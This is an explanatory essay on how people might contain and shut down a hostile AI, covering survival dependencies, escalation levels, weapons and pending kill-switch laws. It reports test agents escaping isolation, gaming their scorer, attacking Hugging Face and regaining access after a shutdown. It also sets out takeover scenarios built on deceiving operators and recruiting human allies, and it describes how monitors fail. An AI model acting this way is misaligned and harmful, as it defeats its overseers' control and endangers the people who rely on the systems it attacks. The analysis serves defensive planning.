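# What a human defensive mobilization against a hostile AI would need to produce

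## What mobilization is, and what a hostile AI would depend on

Mobilization means turning a society's people, industry and supplies to the needs of a war. In its older, narrower sense, it means calling up reservists and moving them to the front. During the world wars it widened to the whole economy, as governments rationed steel, fuel and labour, told factories what to make and stop making, and paid for plants that no private buyer would have ordered. The United States in the Second World War is the usual model. Its carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to trucks, tanks and aircraft. Between 1940 and 1945 the country built roughly 300,000 military aircraft and more than 2,700 Liberty ships (a standard cargo vessel assembled from prefabricated sections), and about 16 million Americans served in uniform.

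The classical products of mobilization are weapons, ammunition, transport and trained people. These suited an enemy that had armies, fleets and factories of its own and lost once they were gone. But mobilization also produced protective equipment. By September 1939 Britain had given out about 38 million gas masks, which kept people at work. Defensive mobilization means turning industry, stocks and labour to whatever a society's defence needs, and the definition doesn't specify the products. If the opponent were an AI system, the right products would depend on what that system needs to keep operating, and on what people need while they take those things away from it.

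### Loss of control and hostile AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same definition ("no clear path to regaining control"), which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

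Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, sets the bar lower. For him a loss-of-control event occurs whenever AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, and a "rogue AI" is the system responsible. The gap between the definitions is wide. An AI agent that slips its restrictions for a weekend, until somebody switches it off, meets Vermeer's definition and fails the other two. (Vermeer goes on to analyse only the catastrophic end of his own range.)

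Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, where for example many automated systems interact faster than people can intervene, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works to undermine human control. A hostile AI, meaning an AI system outside human control that acts against people, belongs to the adversarial kind. An accidental spiral ends when somebody breaks the link between the systems involved, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Because an adversary changes its behaviour in response to each measure, he recommends deliberate steps of rising severity, each of which stays in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

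### Five things it needs to keep running

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, its model weights, and anyone with access can copy that file like any other. Destroying one copy therefore settles little. But a file does nothing by itself. It has to run on compute, meaning chips and machines, and those machines have needs of their own. Gruetzemacher lists five survival dependencies:

- data centers, which house the compute;
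- networks, which connect copies of the AI to one another and to everything else;
- autonomous robots, for work in the physical world;
- production, the plants that make the hardware;
- power generation and distribution.

He argues that an AI needs all five to function at global scale, but that some of them are enough for it to survive in one place or region. He lists them roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, from least to most, with power last.

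The list comes from reasoning rather than observation, since nobody has had to fight such a system, but most of it is hard to dispute. Software cannot run without electricity, for example. But people depend on much the same things. Hospitals, waterworks and food distribution run on the power and networks that a defender might want to cut. Gruetzemacher adds that defenders may not know which machines the AI occupies, in which case the disruption would have to be indiscriminate.

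Gruetzemacher also splits the response into two jobs, containment and neutralization. Containment stops the AI from operating freely and spreading. A dormant AI, or one confined to a few machines, counts as contained, so containment does not require destroying every copy. Neutralization removes the contained AI so that people can safely switch services back on. Without it, the AI would resume where it left off as soon as the power or the network returned. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that has stored its weights in pieces on household devices, along with a small program that watches the news for signs of recovery and then restarts it. The example is speculative, and he concedes that the computation might be excessive. His surest remedy is to leave the old networks and computers off for good and replace them, which is where neutralization most clearly depends on manufacturing. He thinks it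 unlikely that anyone would choose this unless the damage were near-existential.

Responses fall into three classes by severity.

Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single facility. In Gruetzemacher's example, an agent spreads malware from one data center, and its operators notice and terminate it.

Class 1 places serious restrictions on critical infrastructure. A government might order several cloud regions offline, cut the network links that serve them and recall autonomous vehicles. Gruetzemacher expects an abrupt step up from Class 0, because an incident that has spread beyond one data center will probably not stop at two or three.

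Class 2 is the wide-scale emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as a country switching off its own power grid. He expects the collateral damage to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and reserves the measure for when humanity's disempowerment is imminent.

His rule for moving up a class is that the damage from the incident should be of about the same order as the damage the measure itself would do. Anything that makes a shutdown easier to live through, such as food stocks or backup power, therefore means that leaders could justify ordering one after a less damaging incident. Those supplies matter during the fight as well as in the aftermath.

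### Four cases

How much a mobilization achieves depends on where the AI runs and who maintains its machines. Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

- **(a) Software in data centers whose owners cooperate.** People own the machines, can find them and are willing to switch them off. Gruetzemacher's "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has just got free but still relies on identifiable compute, is a dangerous version of this.
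- **(b) Copies spread over many machines, without robots.** Gruetzemacher has a close match in what he calls an ARA swarm: autonomous replicating agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, unsophisticated one by one and very hard to eradicate together. Class 1 measures assume that the authorities can reach the infrastructure that matters. Here they may not be able to.
- **(c) An AI acting through human helpers or a captured state.** People whom the AI has paid, persuaded or threatened run and guard its hardware, or a government does so. Gruetzemacher's framework has no separate place for this case, although he mentions persuasion and the control of money among the means an AI might use.
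- **(d) An AI with its own robots, factories and power.** This comes closest to the threat that Vermeer posits, an AI able to "survive and function without human maintainers".

In cases (a), (b) and (c), people still maintain the hardware. Disks fail, cooling systems leak and transformers burn out, and someone has to repair or replace them. An AI that drove away its human workforce in any of these cases would gradually lose its machines. In case (d) the AI no longer depends on human maintenance, so the defenders lose most of their leverage short of physical force.

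### How near this is

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is. It judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It said loss of control would require three things at once: capabilities that could significantly undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, still rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, and treats that as a reason to keep monitoring their components,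 given how severe the harm would be.

The evidence on the larger cases is mostly arguments and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by AI agents outside human control. Vermeer considers the drastic technical options, including a global internet shutdown and nuclear electromagnetic pulse, unlikely to be reliable.

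There is one well-documented small case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks with software tools.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models with reduced safeguards could exploit software flaws on a set of 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks found that they could leave one another messages on a shared internal server, and they reached the internet through the same server.

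METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so these figures are estimates.

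According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Stopping the agents took longer. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. It had cut off the agents' access by July 13. The attack had already weakened considerably on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until July 20. It then stopped the tests, blocked the agents' outgoing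 network access and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down and their weights locked away, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. Only OpenAI has given an account of events from July 20 on, because METR's investigation covered events only through July 13.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals that the company missed, and OpenAI's technical report supports this account. An alert on June 27 led responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 OpenAI took the shared server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. On July 19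 agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The rebuilt message board and the regained access are both small examples of containment without neutralization, and they support Gruetzemacher's distinction better than his example of the household devices does.

Even so, the incident was much less serious than the worse cases. The models ran on OpenAI's computers and used outside servers as relays and storage. Their owner wanted to stop them and could, so this was a mild instance of case (a) with a Class 0 response. The agents were trying to get a high test score, and had no robots, power supply or human helpers. The incident was a loss-of-control event by Vermeer's definition but not by that of the *International AI Safety Report*, since regaining control took two companies some very difficult weeks and little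 more. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", which seems fair as a description of the models' propensity for intrusion and skill at it, but the incident provides little evidence about whether an AI could hold on to infrastructure that its owners want back.

### Three tests for a product

A defensive mobilization might produce anything from shells to paper forms. Whether an item is worth making depends on which of the AI's five dependencies it attacks or which human function it preserves, how fast factories and depots can supply it, and whether it works without trusted networks.

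If the first question has no answer for a product, that product would not help in this fight. The July agents needed hours, while a new production line needs months or years, so only products already in depots count in the opening phase. New production matters for a long outage and for the rebuilding after it, which could also last months.

The question about networks comes from the incident. The credentials that the agents collected included some for Hugging Face's private network and its staff messaging platform, so defenders who coordinated over those systems might have revealed their plans to the intruder. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models over the internet, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a model that it could run on its own machines,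 and it advises other defenders to have one vetted and ready beforehand. A product that fails this test can still be useful in case (a), where the owner of a data center may only have to walk down the corridor and switch something off, but it is hard to see how it could be useful in case (b), where nobody knows which machines are clean.

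## Whether tanks, aircraft and shells would matter

The United States built 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) gives a wartime total of 88,430, compared with 24,050 for Germany and 24,800 for Britain. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, counts about 13,000 aircraft built in 1940, less than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, American munitions output did not peak until late 1943 and early 1944, more than three years after Germany's victories in Western Europe set off the expansion.

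The war in Ukraine is being fought with a different mix of weapons. It still uses huge numbers of shells, and Euromaidan Press puts Russia's peak rate of fire at 40,000 to 60,000 a day. Shell production has risen slowly. According to the US Army, American factories made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month when Russia invaded in February 2022, and about 40,000 a month three years later. Drone production has grown much faster. Ukraine's government says the country built more than two million drones in 2024, and its procurement agency contracted for 300% more in 2026 than in 2025, as Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports. Russia plans a plant in Belarus that could make 100,000 drones a year, according to a Latvian intelligence report cited in hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

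### The case against heavy weapons

Tanks, aircraft and shells win wars by destroying things that the enemy keeps in a known place and can't quickly replace. Losing its tanks may put a division out of the war for months, but an AI with copies elsewhere may lose nothing that matters when a server is destroyed. The AI also has no front line to defend, and its copies could be running on computers in the defenders' own hospitals and banks, which no commander would order artillery to strike.

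Heavy weapons are also slow to produce. The American figures suggest that reaching full output takes years, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only hours. Drones are quicker to make, but they run on chips and software that the defenders would have to trust.

Most modern weapons would be hard to trust because they depend on computers and outside data. Aircraft take their routes and target data from computers on the ground, guided weapons often steer by satellite, and headquarters follow the battle on shared digital maps. Ukraine made one such mapping system, Delta, mandatory for all its units in August 2025. Some weapons also act before anyone can intervene. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes a defensive system that fires on incoming rockets by itself and refers only larger targets, such as aircraft, to a human operator. If an intruder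 had altered such a system's software, the operator might find out only after it had fired.

On February 1, 2026, the American company SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, its satellite internet service. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, found that the cutoff made Russia's existing command problems worse. It also forced Russian drone crews to use more conspicuous antennas, which were easier to find and strike. ISW doesn't think the cutoff decided the fighting, because Ukraine had prepared its counterattacks for months and had launched them by January 29. The Russians at least knew they had lost their link, whereas troops whose network kept working while an AI read or changed their messages would keep relying on it.

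### The case for them

Switching off a machine requires access to it. If armed people or robots hold a data center, a chip plant or a power station, the human defenders will eventually have to go in, take it and stay there. Bombing the site would be quicker, but it would destroy things the defenders may need afterwards and leave them unsure what was inside.

An AI that operated armed drones or driverless vehicles could also attack the people trying to shut it down, who would need weapons to defend themselves. People whom the AI had paid, threatened or convinced could guard its hardware, sabotage the response or refuse to obey a shutdown order. Police and soldiers already know how to deal with these problems. They would also have to keep public order if a shutdown closed banks and emptied shops.

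Gruetzemacher points out that a widely entrenched AI would almost certainly run in several countries at once, so any country trying to deal with it would need the others' cooperation or have to violate their sovereignty. A government that refused to switch off the AI's machines might give way to diplomacy or sanctions. If it didn't, the other governments would be left with the classical military options.

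### Could an AI without a body win?

The case for weapons assumes that an AI could acquire guards, robots and territory. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that it could in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumes that AIs attack and coordinate with one another, and leaves aside why they would attack. His AIs can do roughly what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, so he makes his argument without assuming superintelligence.

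His argument rests on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used in training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years. Put differently, it could run some 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and do research on how to run still more copies. (The inputs come from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, and he describes the example as simplified.)

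The obvious reply is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. If their hostility became obvious while most of them ran in a few places, people could attack or shut down those places and cut their numbers drastically. So the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

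- Human allies could rent servers and buy land for them. The AIs might recruit these people by deception or blackmail, or with a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. On paper the site would belong to a person, so the authorities might not notice anything odd.
- AIs inside a company could fake the signs of normal work while they used its servers for their own purposes.
- If AIs already operated many military drones and other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory outright or make a deal with a government.

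Once established, the headquarters could buy more computing power and build robots. It might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would help much. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, puts more weight on what the AI would have to build. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he argues that an AI would need people to maintain its constant supply of electricity until it had machines to replace them. A conventional robot industry would be "visible and attacked before completion". Until it was finished, the AI would depend on a few data centers that people could strike or cut off from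 power. He says many stories of AI takeover therefore rely on nanotechnology, here meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves, which could spread quickly and out of sight.

Turchin also describes a threat that doesn't require nanotechnology. An AI takes power in one country and rules through human puppets. It spends about a year having robots build more robots, with chip plants as the main difficulty, then attacks the rest of the world with biological and nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. He considers the AI's country most vulnerable to outside attack during the building phase. The robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and he admits that hiding it could be difficult.

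In both arguments, people provide the AI's first foothold, and there is a period when an attack on the right site could stop it. The outcome depends on whether anyone would recognise the site and act in time. Karnofsky's argument holds only if a very large number of AIs coordinate, their human allies remain useful, and governments either miss the headquarters or are unwilling to attack it. Turchin's point about vulnerability holds only if there is no hidden shortcut such as nanotechnology, the world isn't already full of robots that an AI could take over (an exception he makes himself), and somebody outside is willing to strike.

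That last premise seems the weakest. Chip plants are hard to hide, but outsiders who see a threat may not attack it. The United States and its allies watched North Korea build nuclear weapons for years and did not attack. Turchin adds that an AI that captured a country would gain access to any nuclear weapons it had, which would make outsiders even more reluctant. The July incident, in which agents cooperated with one another, gives Karnofsky's coordination premise a little support, but it does not show that AIs could hold a human organisation together.

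If Turchin's guess of a year is roughly right, the defenders would have less time than the United States needed to reach full output in the 1940s, so they would fight mostly with the heavy weapons they already had. New production would go mainly into ammunition, spare parts and small drones.

### Evidence from Ukraine

No army has fought an AI that controlled its own robots. The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence on how older weapons perform on a battlefield with many drones.

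Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports General Staff figures that attribute 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 to drones, or about 70%. The Latvian intelligence report cited by hirado.hu puts the drones' share of all deaths and injuries in the war at 70–80%. Euromaidan Press puts the share of Russian casualties as high as 90% for first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which are small craft that a pilot steers by video. The Ukrainian numbers come from one side in the war, and Ukrainian units have an incentive to claim hits because they earn points for verified ones and exchange them for more equipment.

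These are shares of human casualties, however, so they are good evidence about what would happen to people on either side of a fight but much weaker evidence about how well drones would do against robots. Ukraine's methods against Russian drones may not carry over fully either. ISW attributes much of Ukraine's success in 2026 to attacks on drone crews and launch positions, 117 of which Ukrainian forces targeted in a single day in May. An AI's drones would have launch sites, but might not have pilots to attack.

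Drones have forced most tanks away from the front, but tanks are still useful. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukrainian surveillance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between August 1 and 24, 2025. In May 2023 it had found 470 on the southern part of the front alone. The Ukrainian commanders he interviewed still wanted tanks, in small groups, to clear enemy positions and draw fire away from the infantry. A tank with the right modifications can take 10–15 hits from FPV drones and remain repairable. One platoon had been using the same four captured tanks for over a year. Commanders valued quick repair most, and they found Western tanks too heavy and too difficult to repair quickly.

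Armour made a limited return in 2026. ISW describes a Ukrainian attack in March that got armoured vehicles 19 km behind positions where observers had previously seen Russian troops, which it says would have been impossible the year before. The attack probably succeeded because Ukraine had first suppressed the Russian drones in that area. In September a Ukrainian military spokesperson said Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to the Kyiv Independent. Tanks can still work, but only for a side that already controls the air just above them.

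Jamming, which drowns out the radio signals that drones and guided weapons depend on, has kept unguided artillery useful. Ukrainian units jam heavily during an assault to protect their troops, but this also interferes with their own drones. Watling found that unguided artillery then becomes disproportionately valuable, since a shell needs no radio link after it leaves the gun. Bad weather also grounds many drones but hardly affects a howitzer firing at a position its crew has already measured. Watling calls laser-guided shells, which home in on a spot of laser light, invulnerable to jamming. But something has to point the laser at the target, and in Ukraine that is often a drone, which jamming can disrupt.

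Jamming would probably do less against an AI than it does against Russia, because it cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which a drone that steers itself doesn't need. Such drones aren't yet reliable. Ukrainian operators told Watling that letting an FPV drone lock on to its target automatically makes it much less effective, except against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas. A newer American-made model, the Hornet, does better. Russian military bloggers complain that their side's jammers don't work against it, and credit its AI functions and Starlink connection. An AI that could run its own factories could presumably build something at least as good. Defenders would therefore need weapons that physically hit drones. Ukrainian forces already use interceptor drones and gun turrets for this, and shoulder-fired missiles against helicopters and cruise missiles.

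Holding ground still takes people and a great deal of support. Watling estimates that an attacking company (roughly a hundred soldiers) probably needs a battalion's worth of supporting units. The best Ukrainian units take five to ten days to capture one contested sector. Two commanders put their losses at about 5% in good terrain and 10% in bad, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults by units that don't use the same methods. Watling notes that this is a small sample, but it gives an idea of the losses that seizing even one well-defended site could involve.

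### Which weapons help in which case

The table rates seven kinds of military goods in each of the four cases.

| Product | (a) Data centers with cooperative owners | (b) Copies on many machines, no robots | (c) Human helpers or a captured state | (d) Own robots, factories and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | None | None | Some, against a state or a defended site | Some, once drones are suppressed |
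| Combat aircraft | None | None | High against a state, none against hidden helpers | High, if crews can trust them |
| Guns and shells | None | None | High against a state, none against hidden helpers | High within range |
| Attack drones | None | None | High against a state, low against hidden helpers | Uncertain |
| Air defence and counter-drone weapons | None | Low | High against a state, some against helpers | Very high |
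| Guards and infantry | Low | Some | Very high | High |
| Engineers and transport | Low | High | High | Very high |

In case (a) the armed forces have almost nothing to do. OpenAI ended the July incident by shutting down its own models, and no quantity of tanks, aircraft, shells or attack drones would have helped it do so sooner. The AI has nothing that flies, so air defence has no use. A few guards could protect the staff and keep anyone from switching the machines back on. The site's own technicians could do most of the engineering, and a few trucks could bring replacement parts.

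The first four rows stay empty in case (b) because the infected machines belong to the people the army is defending, and nobody knows which machines they are. Air defence would matter only if the copies took over civilian drones, and even then there is a cheaper remedy. Gruetzemacher suggests that robot hardware should require regular cryptographic permission from systems that people control. A drone that didn't receive permission would stop working, so nobody would have to shoot it down. Manufacturers would have to build this in beforehand. Guards would have some value at warehouses and shops during a shutdown. Engineers and transport matter most, because somebody has to replace computers and deliver food while the usual logistics software is off.

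In case (c), the helpers might hide among the population or fortify a site. If they hide, police, investigators and guards would do most of the work. Aircraft and artillery would kill bystanders, and drones would be useful mostly for observation. Some counter-drone weapons would be worth having, since the helpers could buy small drones. Tanks would matter only against a fortified site. Engineers could open the site and make it safe, and transport would bring people there quickly.

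A captured state would have an army, so fighting it would be an ordinary war, and the lessons from Ukraine would apply almost unchanged. Aircraft, shells, attack drones and air defence would be valuable. Infantry would have to take and hold ground, with small numbers of tanks in support. Watling found that protected transport was even more important to Ukrainian forces than tanks. Engineers would dig shelters, clear mines and put netting over the roads. If the state had nuclear weapons, its opponents might never dare to use any of these forces against it.

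In case (d) the defenders would need nearly everything early. Air defence and counter-drone weapons would have to come first, because no other forces could move without them. Their ammunition would run out quickly if the AI's factories could replace its losses. Aircraft could reach distant sites within Turchin's year if their crews could still fly and navigate without suspect software. Guns could fire without a data link, but an army would first have to bring them within range, which is a few tens of kilometres for most artillery. Tanks would have the same limited role they have in Ukraine. Attack drones are cheap and quick to make, but they depend on electronics and often on radio links, and nobody knows how well they would work against machines. Infantry would still have to occupy whatever the defenders captured. All of these forces would depend on engineers and transport. Ukraine now moves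 many supplies with remotely driven ground vehicles, but the defenders would need ordinary trucks and drivers instead if the networks were unsafe.

Trucks, engineering equipment and trained guards are therefore the safest military purchases, since they are useful in cases (b), (c) and (d) and in floods and earthquakes. Air defence and counter-drone weapons come next. They would do little in the milder cases, but they take so long to produce in quantity that a government would have to order them before it knew which case it faced. There is much less reason to build thousands of extra tanks, because they would have limited value in two cases and none in the others, and most would arrive too late.

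## Stopping data centers and chip plants

The easiest way to stop an AI in a data center is for the owner to switch it off. The owner's staff already have the passwords and keys. They don't have to destroy anything, and they can restart the machines if the alarm turns out to be false. OpenAI stopped its own agents this way after the Hugging Face break-in, which required no manufacturing. A government can order a shutdown if the owner hasn't noticed the danger, disputes it, or doesn't want to lose the revenue.

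### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government gave something close to such an order in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did so the same day. Its other models kept running.

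The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. But Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes it as saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that by July 1 the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access,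 still without an explanation.

This is good evidence that an owner can withdraw a widely used model within hours. But it was an easy case, because nothing resisted and the withdrawal only cut off customers' access. That wouldn't necessarily affect an AI already running inside the company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents were in July. The episode also suggests how much harm a mistaken order could do, since two products were unavailable for nearly three weeks over a flaw that the owner considered trivial.

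### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want a standing power for this purpose. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it.

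Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that, under the bill, officials could order an AI company to restrict or shut down a system, but the company would carry out the order itself and officials would have no direct access to its servers. The company would need to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities or stop the model completely. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials would normally try the milder steps first. They could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or pursued a goal that its developer never intended. They could also act if a system's unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

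The bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights and records after a shutdown. Investigators would need them, but preserving them means the bill provides for containing the model and leaves neutralizing it to others.

The bill would cover few companies. It would apply only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A copy running on rented or stolen machines would have no such operator. The July incident might not have counted either, because it began in a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the July agents took over several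 clusters in less than a day. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the case against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to end a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His first objection is strong against an order issued after an intrusion has begun, but weaker against the duty to keep a working off switch, because the company's own staff could use the switch without waiting for a government order.

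Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul worried that a broad mandate would cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the subject. Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay.

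A third bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The reference to internal use matters because it could cover an incident like the one in July.

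None of the three bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The bills' prospects have improved because Democrats will control both houses from January and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. But President Trump could veto them, and he has called fears about AI a hoax.

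### California's order

California may act sooner. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible, though many headlines described the order itself as a kill switch (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

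The resulting recommendations are much stronger than the order. State officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the halt would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the halt once the danger had passed.

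Two further proposals address problems that the July incident exposed. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In July, OpenAI found a model that it had failed to shut down, which shows why a demonstration is more reliable than a written promise.

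California would also gain the power to cap the use of AI to design successor systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's staff have drafted the legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on December 7. The proposed power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. Ordering the developer to act makes sense if it is unwilling, but if it is unable, someone else has to be able to contain the system, such as the company that owns the building or supplies the electricity.

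### No single plug

The usual objection to all these laws is that advanced AI systems run on many computers at once, often in several buildings, so switching off one server may only slow the system down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* makes this point and describes the layers of defence that companies are building in response.

OpenAI has an automated monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the agents unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But on June 27 an alert did reach people, and they decided to let the test continue. The new default of pausing when in doubt may therefore help more than the monitor does.

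Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The business software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials that an agent needs for its work. Salesforce says that an agent can't evade it, but this claim would be more credible from an independent source.

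The objection is correct, but partial control still helps. An AI needs compute for everything it does, so every machine it loses means fewer or slower copies. The July attack, for example, weakened well before OpenAI had stopped every agent. Training a more capable successor generally takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so closing the largest sites could prevent that even if many smaller copies survived.

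The effect of an owner's shutdown depends on which of the four cases the defenders face. In case (a), where the AI is software in data centers with cooperative owners, a shutdown may be enough. In case (b), where copies run on many machines, it stops only the copies whose locations are known. In case (c), the AI's human helpers might ignore the shutdown order, and in case (d), the AI itself owns the facilities.

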